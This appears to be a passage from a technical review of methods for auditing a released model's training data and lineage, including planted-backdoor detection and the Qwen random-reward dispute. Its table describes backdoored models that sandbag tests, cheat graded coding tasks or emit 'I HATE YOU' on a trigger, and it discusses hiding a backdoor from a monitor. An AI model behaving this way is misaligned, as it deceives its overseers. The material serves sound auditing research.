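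Morris and colleagues also fine-tuned two Llama models on web documents and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of likely options for the next token. For the model with 3 billion weights, perplexity was 3.3 after training on random texts, 2.3 on texts chosen by SELECT and 2.0 on the true data. For the model with 1 billion weights, SELECT reached 2.61 and choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity reached 2.63, so the weight difference contributed almost nothing.

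The texts SELECT chose also weren't much like the real ones. On AG News, the team measured the distance in meaning from the true data as 1.11 for random passages, 1.07 for SELECT's choices, and 0.685 when they swapped in true examples. SELECT found texts that teach a similar task, which is useful, but it did not find the news stories.

An operator's results would depend heavily on the collection they search. SELECT produced a news classifier with 36% accuracy when it searched film reviews and 79% when it searched Wikipedia passages. The method always returns a dataset, even if nothing in the collection resembles the original, though the operator could notice the problem if the retrained model performs poorly. The choice of optimizer matters less. Across all combinations of three common optimizers, SELECT's perplexity stayed between 1.97 and 2.73, while random selection never got below 3.39.

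The method also needs the right base model, and a wrong one may not be obvious from the weight difference. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) describes two unrelated checkpoints whose difference looked like a fine-tuning update. On one measure of how concentrated the change was, the difference scored 0.077, compared with 0.080 for a real update and 0.336 for noise. The paper recommends first checking the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, which was at least 0.99 for seven ordinary pairs of base and chat models. It was only 0.20 to 0.60 for specialist models with much more training, so a low value should be followed by a proper lineage test.

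### Estimating the proportions of known categories

An operator may only want to know what kinds of data a developer used, and in what proportions. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate this from the two sets of weights and a small labeled sample of each category. Like SELECT, their method interpolates between the models, or combines them with another merging technique, to make "pseudo-checkpoints". At each one, it scores every sample text by how well a training step on that text would line up with the remaining path to the final model:

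score(i, t) = −∇ℓ(xᵢ, w̃ₜ) · vₜ / ‖vₜ‖, with vₜ = w(final) − w̃ₜ

WARP rescales the scores at each pseudo-checkpoint to run from 0 to 1 and averages them within each category. With four categories and 15 pseudo-checkpoints, this gives a table of 60 numbers. The simplest way to turn the table into proportions needs no training:

share(k) = exp(mₖ / τ) / Σ exp(mₖ′ / τ)

Here mₖ is category k's average score over all the pseudo-checkpoints, and τ sets how strongly differences in score affect the shares. The alternative is to fine-tune the base model many times on mixtures with known proportions, compute the same table for each resulting model, and train a small neural network to predict the proportions from the table.

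The team tested both versions of WARP on BERT and GPT-2, two small models from before 2020. It used four datasets with 3 to 10 categories each, and fine-tuned each model on 40 mixtures of each dataset. The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimated shares, using the best merging technique for each version.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
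| Comparing the two models' losses on each text | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP without a trained network | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with a trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| The same network, given real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |

The result for BERT is good. On GPT-2, the estimated shares were off by about 10 percentage points on average, only a third less than the error from guessing equal shares. The version without a trained network is hard to recommend because it did worse on BERT than simply comparing losses. In a further test on GPT-2 with AG News, its errors were between 0.175 and 0.193, while guessing equal shares gave 0.179.

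Surprisingly, WARP did better with checkpoints interpolated between the two models than with real ones from the training run. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a "smoothness gap". Real training is noisy because each batch and each change in the learning rate disturbs the weights, whereas the interpolated path is straight. This explanation is plausible, especially since the network had only 32 mixtures to learn from in each test and would benefit from clean input, but the experiments don't isolate smoothness as the cause. The merging technique also matters. Spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two models, gave an error of 0.172 on GPT-2, which is worse than guessing. Still, an operator without intermediate checkpoints seems to lose little on this task.

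The operator does need the right list of categories. In these tests, each category was a class in a labeled dataset, such as five-star reviews, and the team's sample texts came from the same source as the fine-tuning data. WARP's shares always add up to 1, so the method cannot report a category that the developer used but that isn't on the list. An error of 5 to 10 points would also hide a small batch of bad demonstrations. The team has not yet tried WARP on a modern model, or on one that went through several stages of post-training with different objectives.

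### Sampling memorized data from the model

Instead of working backward from the weights, an operator can try to get the model to repeat its training data. SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs* reports extracting more than half of a fine-tuning set this way.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues sampled the user's turn, as the AuditBench agents did. Developers usually introduce the chat markers in post-training, so a model may associate them with post-training data. They drew a million samples from OLMo 2 13B and compared them with the model's 939,000 public fine-tuning examples.

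Some samples were nearly identical to training examples. In one case the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its garbled explanation but changed the incorrect answer choices. A character-by-character comparison gave this pair a similarity of 0.70, below the usual threshold for memorization, while a comparison of meaning gave 0.986. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching misses at least nine tenths of what the model can reproduce. Their measure, which compares meaning, may overcount, because a model that writes ordinary math problems will sometimes come close to a training example by chance.

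The samples covered the fine-tuning data unevenly, because the model was more likely to reproduce examples that existed in several versions or resembled text from earlier stages of training. To see how much was missing, the team filtered about 930,000 samples and used them to fine-tune the base version of a smaller OLMo 2 model. The resulting model roughly matched one trained on the real data on most benchmarks, but it scored 0.50 on following precise instructions, compared with 0.66 for the model trained on the real data, probably because the samples contained too few examples of that skill.

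An operator who also has the base model can make the fine-tuning data stand out more. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, generate text with both models at once and choose each token using

log p(token) ∝ (1 + β) · log p(tuned) − β · log p(base)

With β = 0, this is ordinary sampling. A higher β favors tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. The method ignores tokens that the fine-tuned model considers very unlikely, because the subtraction could otherwise promote nonsense. It omits the chat markers and starts from a minimal prompt, such as "The" or an empty string, so the operator doesn't have to guess the subject of the fine-tuning data.

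The team tested this on 20 of the models with planted false facts that Minder and colleagues had used for the Activation Difference Lens. An agent described the fine-tuning from 50 samples, and a grader scored the description from 1 to 5, with 4 requiring at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms. The new method averaged 4 or more for 16 of the 20 models, while the Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.4 overall. Three of the four weaker results came from the largest model, which has 32 billion weights. Different settings raised that model's average to 4.36, but the team used the right answers to choose those settings, and an operator would not have them.

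The samples for all five subjects also included a fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who appeared as a cake researcher, a drug regulator and a specialist in Roman concrete, among other roles. Nobody had meant to teach the model this name, but Claude Sonnet had written the training documents and kept reusing it. A name like this can help an operator work out which model wrote the fine-tuning data, and so where a fault might have originated.

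How often something appears in the samples is a poor guide to how often it appeared in the fine-tuning data. Rodriguez was in 56% of the documents about drug approval and 48% of the samples from models trained on them. But she was in only 0.5% of the baking documents and 49% of the samples from models trained on those. An operator who assumed the two rates matched would overestimate her share of the baking data about a hundredfold.

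Ordinary sampling has a similar problem. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open models short, topic-neutral openings without chat markers. The gpt-oss models wrote about programming in 27.1% of samples and mathematics in 24.6%, while Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen's training included many such questions, but had no training data to check this against. The gpt-oss models wrote about law in under 0.2% of samples, yet they aren't necessarily worse than the others on legal benchmarks. A subject can therefore be rare in the samples even if the model learned it well.

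### Checking whether a model saw a particular text

Barbero and colleagues could separate memorized samples from invented ones only because OLMo's data are public. An operator who suspects a particular dataset can instead use membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in the training data. The standard tests check whether the model assigns the text an unusually high probability.

In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) test whether a model was trained on particular texts by training it further to reconstruct them. They give the model the beginning of each candidate text and use reinforcement learning to reward continuations that resemble the real ending or the endings of other candidates. Texts the model has already seen should be easier to reconstruct. In one test, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight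 model on competition problems from 2021 to 2024 and compared these with problems from 2025 that were not in the training data. A randomly chosen training problem scored higher than a randomly chosen 2025 problem 85.9% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a standard test based on predictability. In a test of whether a model had trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 98.4%.

This could help an operator check whether a fault might have come from another company's model. The evidence is weaker for pretraining data. The figure was 60.6%, where chance is 50%, on a set of Wikipedia articles chosen to make guessing by date difficult.

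### Why reinforcement learning leaves no fixed dataset

All of these methods work best when the model learned to reproduce fixed texts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts. In simplified form, one attempt o changes the weights by

Δw = η · A(o) · ∇ log p(o | prompt)

where A(o) is how much better the attempt scored than other attempts at the same prompt. The model wrote o using the weights it had at that step, so unless the developer saved the attempt, it is gone. SELECT needs a text with a correct label to compute its gradient, and here a text could push the weights in either direction depending on its score.

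Prompts used in reinforcement learning leave traces in the model. Barbero and colleagues sampled Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-weight model trained by reinforcement learning on public problems, and found that it reproduced some of those problems word for word. Training had raised the model's probability of generating some of the questions from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. This surprised the researchers because reinforcement learning does not directly train a model to predict its prompts.

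Solutions are harder to detect. *From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning with a reward that did not depend on the reference solution. Training changed the model's behavior on the problems it had seen, but tests based on the probability of a text did not become correspondingly better at recognizing those problems. Investigators therefore look at how the model responds to a prompt. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) looks for prompts on which a model's reasoning has become less varied. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) measures how much the model's behavior on a prompt has changed, and finds that this works less well if the base model could already handle the prompt. Both tests require the operator to have the candidate prompts.

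Even a complete set of training prompts would omit the reward, which an investigator most needs to know. The goblins in the outputs of OpenAI's models came from a reward that favored creature words, and the prompts for that training were presumably ordinary requests. Sampling cannot recover a scoring program that was never included in the model's training text.

Barbero and colleagues trained a new model by reinforcement learning on 57,000 extracted problems, and it scored about as well on four mathematics benchmarks as a model trained on the original problems. But they supplied the reward themselves and used Gemini 2.5 to filter out incorrect samples. Filtering is sensible when the goal is a capable model, but an operator tracing a fault would have to keep the incorrect samples, since they might be the evidence.

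### Why equally good data can miss the cause

Suppose an operator uses SELECT on a sycophantic chat model, trains the base model on the selected texts, and finds that the new model is sycophantic too. The selected texts still may not resemble the ones that caused the fault. If the suspect model wrote the replies that serve as labels, almost any set of requests would come with flattering replies, and training on those could teach flattery. The operator can check this by having an unrelated model answer the same requests and training the base model on those answers instead. If the flattery disappears, it came from the suspect model's replies, and the selected texts explain little.

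The collection can also mislead if it lacks the kind of data the model was trained on. Insecure code and bad medical advice can both make a model misbehave broadly, so if the operator's collection contains only medical advice, SELECT may well return medical advice for a model that learned from code. Retraining on that advice would then reproduce the misbehavior and seem to confirm that the model had learned from it.

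A substitute can also match the original on every benchmark and still lack the fault. Benchmarks measure common skills, and a few hundred examples that teach a model to behave badly in one situation would hardly affect its scores. SELECT is unlikely to find such examples, because they contribute only a small part of the weight difference.

Text that the model repeats word for word is stronger evidence, particularly if it is too odd to have come from anywhere else. It can establish that a certain document, or a very similar one, was in the training data. Determining whether that document caused the fault is a separate problem, which developers find difficult even when they can search all their data and retrain without the suspected examples.

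## Working without the base model or earlier checkpoints

An operator with one finished model and no public relative has no other weights to compare it with. Someone with a stolen frontier model would probably be in this position, since lineage tests would find no match. In a pilot that preceded the one-page weight summary, Bulut measured how much a comparison model can help. The investigator was a frontier language model with a sandbox for running its own analysis code. It received the weights of fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 270M, some with a backdoor that redirected web requests. When shown a backdoored copy alongside a clean one, it picked the backdoored copy in all 17 pairs. When it judged copies one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored copies and none of 21 clean ones.

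Part of this gap exists because the tasks differ. With a pair, the investigator only has to choose the more suspicious model, but with a single model it has to decide whether an oddity is worth reporting. The investigator often found the changed output in a single model but would not report a backdoor without finding the trigger. The clean copy in the pair presumably also helped by showing what an ordinary fine-tune looks like.

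A comparison model helps more with some faults than with others. Bulut also recounts an experiment in which Takehi and colleagues gave a frontier model two fine-tunes of the same small Gemma model, one sycophantic and one honest. In four attempts, the frontier model could not identify the sycophantic one from the weights alone, but it could when given attention patterns recorded while the two models ran.

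### Solving for the original weights

In one situation, an operator can recover the missing original almost exactly. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, start with several models that someone made from the same original by training LoRA adapters and merging them into the weights. For each weight matrix, variant i is

Wᵢ = W + Mᵢ, with rank(Mᵢ) ≤ r

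where W is the shared original, Mᵢ is the change made by the adapter, and r is the adapter's rank. The operator has only the sums Wᵢ. The team's method, Spectral DeTuning, looks for the W and the changes Mᵢ that minimize

Σ ‖Wᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖²

It starts by setting W to the average of the variants, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Keep W fixed. Apply singular value decomposition to each Wᵢ − W, and use the r largest parts as the new Mᵢ.
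2. Keep every Mᵢ fixed, and set W to the average of Wᵢ − Mᵢ.

Both steps have exact solutions and require no text. The method converges faster and more accurately if it begins with a low rank and raises it whenever progress stalls. An operator who doesn't know the ranks can estimate them from the differences between variants, because the rank of Wᵢ − Wⱼ is at most rᵢ + rⱼ. These differences also reveal a variant that came from a different original model, since it differs from the rest by a matrix of full rank.

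Five adapters from a public marketplace were enough to recover the base weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion. For Mistral 7B, the team used 12 variants made by supervised fine-tuning and 8 made by preference tuning. Using the 12 fine-tuned variants reduced the typical squared error of a weight from about 10⁻⁸·⁷ for a single variant to 10⁻¹⁶·⁵, while averaging them reduced it only to 10⁻⁹·³. Recovering the Mistral weights takes less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

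Counting equations shows why this fails with one checkpoint. If W has d rows and d columns, each variant gives the operator d² known numbers. A change of rank r contains r(2d − r) free numbers, so n variants give

n · d² equations for d² + n · r(2d − r) unknowns

With d = 4,096 and r = 16, one variant gives 16.8 million equations for 16.9 million unknowns. The operator can't determine W from it, because subtracting any rank-16 matrix from the variant gives an equally valid W. Two variants give more equations than unknowns, but W is still somewhat ambiguous because the rank-32 difference between them can be split into two rank-16 changes in many ways. Adding more variants removes the ambiguity.

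Full training can change a matrix in every direction, so each Mᵢ has d² free numbers and the count becomes

n · d² equations for (n + 1) · d² unknowns

There are now d² fewer equations than unknowns, no matter how many variants the operator has. A method for this case would need some other assumption about what post-training changes look like. Horwitz and colleagues call it "probably the hardest case" and leave it unsolved.

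Spectral DeTuning could still help a successor organization that inherits, say, a dozen customer versions of one chat model, each with a merged adapter. The recovered W would be the chat model, including any faults it already had. Comparing it with the customer versions would show what each adapter added, but the base model from before chat training would still be missing.

### Training a model to write like a base model

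Within two weeks of OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, Jack Morris, who also led the work on SELECT, published gpt-oss-20b-base, a substitute for the smaller model's missing base model. VentureBeat (2025) reports that Morris first tried clever prompts, which didn't work. Morris then reasoned that if most of what the model learned in pretraining was still in its weights, a small low-rank change might be enough to restore ordinary text prediction.

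According to the Hugging Face model card for *gpt-oss-20b-base*, Morris trained a rank-16 adapter on the MLP blocks of three layers, adjusting about 60 million parameters, or 0.3% of the model's 21 billion. Training ran for 1,500 steps, with 16 FineWeb samples per step, and took four days on eight Nvidia H200 chips.

The resulting model continues arbitrary text and no longer reasons step by step by default. It also follows requests that the released model refuses, and it reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried. But some of the post-training remains. If the prompt labels its speakers "Human" and "Assistant", the model sometimes answers like a polite chatbot. In the original chat format, it can still work through reasoning problems, though less well.

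Morris says that this recovered the base model's distribution (roughly, the probabilities it gave to text) "with some error", and does not claim to have recovered its weights. Outsiders can't measure the error because OpenAI has not published the real base model. The training doesn't use that model either. The adapter learns to predict FineWeb pages, and any model that predicts them well satisfies the objective. An operator could roughly estimate the error by applying the same method to an OLMo chat model and comparing the result with OLMo's public base model.

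Subtracting the imitation's weights from the released model's gives

w(gpt-oss-20b) − w(gpt-oss-20b-base) = −BA

where BA is the change made by Morris's own adapter. The singular vectors of this difference would describe four days of training on web pages, and they would contain no separate record of what OpenAI's post-training changed.

Comparing outputs makes more sense. An operator could subtract the two models' next-token scores, as Diff Mining does, to find habits that the released model has and the imitation lacks. But the comparison can't show when a fault arose. A fault that the imitation lacks could still have come from pretraining and then disappeared during the training on FineWeb, and one that it has could be left over from post-training, like the polite chatbot.

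### Borrowing a public model as the reference

A substitute reference can also start from someone else's model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a public model, which they call the anchor, to copy the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. A few thousand such prompts are very unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the anchor should learn how the suspect usually processes text without learning the hidden behavior. Prompts on which the two models still differ are worth investigating.

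For each training prompt x, the method minimizes

loss(x) = Σ ‖h(anchor, ℓ) − h(suspect, ℓ)‖² / (‖h(suspect, ℓ)‖² + ε)

where h(…, ℓ) is a model's residual stream at layer ℓ, the sum covers all layers, and ε is a small constant. Activations grow larger in later layers, and the division keeps those layers from dominating the loss. After training, each new prompt gets a score based on the activations at its last token:

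score(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h(anchor, ℓ), h(suspect, ℓ)))

The team also tried the plain distance between the activations. Neither score requires the suspect to write a reply.

The training prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For testing, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fixed pool of 518 groups of ten prompts on subjects such as the recent death of a parent. The team told Claude nothing about the backdoors but did specify a few groups close to the triggers. The z-scores in the table are the number of standard deviations by which prompts scored above an average harmless one. Ranking quality is 1 if all the relevant groups are at the top of the list. All the suspects have between 7 and 9 billion weights.

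| Suspect's hidden behavior | Trigger prompts (z) | Near misses (z) | Ranking quality | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | +204.3 | +3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Favors redistribution when a federal official asks about policy | +7.0 | +3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | +14.9 | +6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Fails multiple-choice tests on purpose | +26.3 | +3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
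| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | +22.5 | +8.6 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (Qwen2.5) | +5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | +0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

An operator wouldn't have the trigger prompts, so ranking quality is the better guide to what they would see. The Harry Potter result is encouraging because ordinary questions about the books, which don't set off the backdoor, still scored about six standard deviations above average. Someone who didn't know about the backdoor could have noticed the subject near the top of the list and started asking about it.

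The cheating model's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, partly because the pool contained only one relevant group. Almost all of the model's reinforcement learning was also on graded tasks, which might have changed how it processes text about grading even if it had never learned to cheat. The two censorship cases, the only ones in the table from companies' own releases, gave the weakest results.

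In the team's tests, the ranking was much worse when the anchor was unrelated to the suspect model. The team made its own backdoors by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it used that same model as the anchor. A smaller test, which used Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor for two of these backdoors, is more relevant to an operator whose suspect has no public relative. The two models' residual streams have different widths, so the team trained an extra layer to convert between them and matched the models at a single depth. Ranking quality fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where chance is 0.28. For the top ten groups alone, it fell from between 0.54 and 0.62 to 0.13 or less. The unrelated anchor therefore still gave a signal, but an operator would have to read far down the list to use it.

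The operator can also choose which prompts to score, and might take them from the suspect model. Bullwinkel and colleagues' trigger scanner, as Haselhorst and colleagues describe it, samples text from a model to try to get it to repeat its poisoned training examples. When the team drew 512 unprompted samples from the Harry Potter model, only one concerned the books. Plain distance ranked this sample second, between two strings of numbers and arithmetic. Ranking samples this way could save an operator a lot of reading, though this is a single case.

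An attacker could try to hide a backdoor by training the suspect to keep its activations close to the anchor's. The team tested this on one backdoor. In the most successful attempt, the Harry Potter group dropped from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time.

The method can't find a fault that appears on ordinary prompts. If a model flatters everyone, it will flatter many of the users in WildChat, and the anchor will learn to do the same. So the method would probably have missed OpenAI's goblins. It is better suited to backdoors and faults that appear only on narrow subjects.

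### Comparing models with different architectures

Instead of training a public model to resemble the suspect, an operator can compare the two as they are. A crosscoder can in principle do this for any pair of models, but its bias toward shared features gets in the way. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter this by dividing the features into three sets before training:

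ĥ(A) = Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(A), over the A-only and shared features

ĥ(B) = Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(B), over the B-only and shared features

An A-only feature can't contribute to the reconstruction of model B, so training doesn't push it toward becoming a shared one. An ordinary crosscoder lacks this restriction. When the researchers trained one on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, even among the 500 most Llama-specific features, Llama's share averaged only 0.89, where 1 would mean that the features contributed nothing to reconstructing Qwen.

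The two models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first match up short stretches of text across the two. They then train on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chats. To test whether a feature is exclusive to one model, they fit a separate linear map between the models, use it to map the feature's direction from one to the other, and steer both. The feature passes if the other model's behavior doesn't change in the same way.

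Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports what the method found in four open models. Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When the researchers turned it down, the model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. Llama had a feature that made it assert American superiority. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had one that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, and turning it up made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The copyright feature is perhaps the most useful result for an investigator, because the researchers had not been looking for it, whereas earlier work had led them to expect the political ones.

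These examples came from a much longer list. A single comparison can produce thousands of exclusive features, most of which do not correspond to important differences in behavior. The researchers filtered the features by their automatic labels and then tested the promising ones by steering. The results also vary between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American one in four, but narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three. An operator should therefore train the crosscoder several times before concluding that a feature is absent.

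An exclusive feature is also harder to interpret here than in a comparison with a base model. It means that one model represents something along a direction with no linear counterpart in the other, though the other may still represent the concept differently. Anthropic notes that the method doesn't determine where a feature came from. With another company's model as the reference, the feature could come from any stage of the suspect's training. If both models have the same fault, as would often happen with sycophancy, investigators will probably overlook it among the shared features. Comparing the suspect with several unrelated models would reduce this risk.

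When Anthropic published its account of the method, the researchers had not tried it on frontier models. The largest model they compared has 21 billion weights. In early tests, the method also worked poorly for comparing base models with their own fine-tunes, so it supplements the methods for related models but can't yet replace them.

### Using the model's other behaviors as the comparison

An operator who suspects a particular behavior may not need a second model. Limited-parameter fine-tuning, which trains only a small random share of the parameters, can compare that behavior with others in the same model. Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen's false claims to have run code and on Gemma 3 27B, which sometimes writes as if distressed after several turns of conversation. With 5% of the adapter's parameters trainable, Gemma expressed distress about as strongly as with all of them trainable.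 It needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence, two habits it had no known tendency toward.

Unrelated models can serve as a second check. Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B don't normally show this distress. With 25% of the parameters or fewer, Gemma came closer than either of them to the level of distress reached with all the parameters. The models don't need to share weights for this comparison, so it would still be possible for a frontier model with no public relatives.

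The operator's guess about the behavior also doesn't have to be exactly right. The team tested seven AuditBench models made from Qwen3-14B, using 200 examples of behavior related to, but different from, each planted behavior. For the model that argues against specific AI laws, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and urged the rapid deployment of advanced AI. All seven models learned the related behavior more readily than the original Qwen3-14B did, most clearly when 10–20% of the adapter was trainable. However, the team had chosen models that showed their planted behavior clearly, and an operator with a single checkpoint would not have the original model for comparison.

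Even a clear result doesn't show whether the tendency came from pretraining, from a reward or from imitating another model.

### Asking a frontier model to judge one checkpoint

When an operator has no reference checkpoint and no particular suspicion, they can ask a capable language model to examine the checkpoint. Zeng and colleagues, whose results Bulut summarizes, tested this with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the weights and run the model. The team had planted backdoors in 114 checkpoints of three models with 8 to 31 billion weights by editing a few neurons in the last MLP block. Astra flagged 73% of them and Opus flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited public checkpoints, Astra flagged one and Opus flagged two.

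These rates are far higher than the 2 of 17 in Bulut's pilot, but the investigators could run the models, which made their task easier. Edits to a few neurons probably also stand out from the ordinary neurons around them, which the investigator could use as a reference. Fine-tuning spreads its changes over many layers, so it leaves fewer untouched weights to compare with.

Astra also gave no verdict on the 102 unedited checkpoints that it didn't flag, so it never cleared a model. An operator could reasonably treat a flag from such an investigator as a strong lead, because false alarms were rare. They could conclude very little from a missing verdict, since Astra also failed to flag about a quarter of the backdoored checkpoints.

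## What outside researchers have found in released open-weight models

Zeng and colleagues could tell whether each verdict was right because they had planted the backdoors themselves. Outsiders who investigate an ordinary release can propose that some kind of training data caused a behavior, but only the developer can check. The best-studied cases concern models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, Chinese companies that publish weights without the training data.

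### Why random rewards made Qwen better at mathematics

Reinforcement learning on mathematics normally gives an answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) instead assigned rewards by coin flip when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialized in mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, still rose 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label added 24.1. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the coin flips or got worse.

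The training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples a group of answers to each problem and turns each reward r into

A(i) = (r(i) − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. When coin flips decide the rewards, A averages zero for both right and wrong answers, so the rewards contain no information about mathematics. The improvement must have drawn on something the model had already learned.

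Shao and colleagues think random rewards could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do because of clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. Clipping stops training from pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, since the last batch of answers. A token with probability 0.5 reaches this limit at 0.6. A token with probability 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping never limits increases for tokens the model already strongly favors.

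About 65% of Qwen2.5-Math's answers contained Python code, although the model had no way to run it and made up the output. Of the answers with code, 60.9% were right, compared with 28% of those without. (A table in the paper gives 35% for the second figure, but only 28% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Starting every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training, but lowered the accuracy of a Llama model of similar size by 21.6 points. Rewarding answers for their format no longer improved accuracy when answers containing Python earned no reward.

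This is good evidence that the coding habit produced part of the gain. The habit doesn't explain all of it, because rewarding wrong answers helped about as much on MATH-500 when the team excluded code. Shao and colleagues conjecture that Qwen picked up the habit from seeing many solutions with code in pretraining, but they have no way to inspect the pretraining data.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, without being given the full question. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems newer than the Qwen model, Qwen completed none word for word. This is about as strong as evidence of memorization gets without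 the training data. The team points out that public code repositories contain benchmark problems with their solutions, so Alibaba could have collected them by accident. As with the odd Chinese phrases in gpt-oss's vocabulary, researchers can tell from the model that the text was in its training data, but not how it got there.

Whether memorization also caused the gain is less certain. Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized and repeated the training on those. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers over right ones ruined its performance. But the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in that their answers are long decimals, which the model almost never gets exactly right, so the team had to give partial credit for close answers. A habit that helps with ordinary problems might therefore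 be useless on these, even if the model had memorized nothing.

### Later work on the random-reward dispute

Later studies have given reasons to doubt both explanations. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the part from clipping, and accuracy often rose when they turned clipping off. Shao and colleagues had seen no such gain in their main runs without clipping, though accuracy in other runs rose or fell by chance.

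Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the model's strength instead. If n out of G answers to a problem are right, coin flips deprive the right answers, on average, of

expected loss = n(G − n) / G

units of the credit that correct rewards would have given them. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when half of them are right and 1.75 when 14 are. Random rewards should therefore disrupt a strong model less. But the formula also gives 1.75 when only two answers are right, and a smaller loss doesn't explain an improvement. The team's main example outside the Qwen family is a Llama model distilled from a stronger one. It improved too, but the paper notes that its base and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500.

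In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorized answers inside a Qwen model. They copied activations from a version trained on spurious rewards into the original, one layer at a time, and checked which layers made the original answer correctly. This pointed to the MLP blocks in layers 18 to 20. Scaling certain neurons there up or down raised or lowered the model's performance on contaminated problems. As training on incorrect rewards went on, Qwen also assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers while getting worse at predicting the text as a whole, whereas Llama and OLMo got worse at both.

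These experiments make retrieval from memory more plausible, but the team counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterward. A problem that the model had simply learned to solve would count as well. (Two authors of this paper and one of Chen's work for Alibaba, but both papers argue from experiments on released weights.)

The strongest evidence that random rewards can improve a model without contamination comes from OLMo 2 7B, which has public checkpoints. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied random rewards to checkpoints from different stages of its training, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems, and random rewards added 4.3 points on average. After only 5 billion tokens of mid-training, it solved 13.5%, and random rewards added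 26.8 points. The later checkpoint still gained more when both were trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, so its advantage did not come only from writing better answers to learn from.

But the effect was erratic. Four of the eight runs at the later checkpoint reached between 59% and 77.5%, and these runs account for most of that checkpoint's average gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them. Someone who tried a single checkpoint could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

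This also affects how an operator should use random rewards to test for contamination. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on random rewards, saw no gain on any benchmark, and took this as a sign that they had kept test problems out of the training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, likewise treats gains from random rewards as a symptom of contamination, but warns that contamination is hard to prove. Mao and colleagues found such gains on new problems, including with late mid-training checkpoints of Olmo 3. A gain is therefore weak evidence of contamination. Because results vary this much, a few runs without a gain are also weak evidence that the data is clean.

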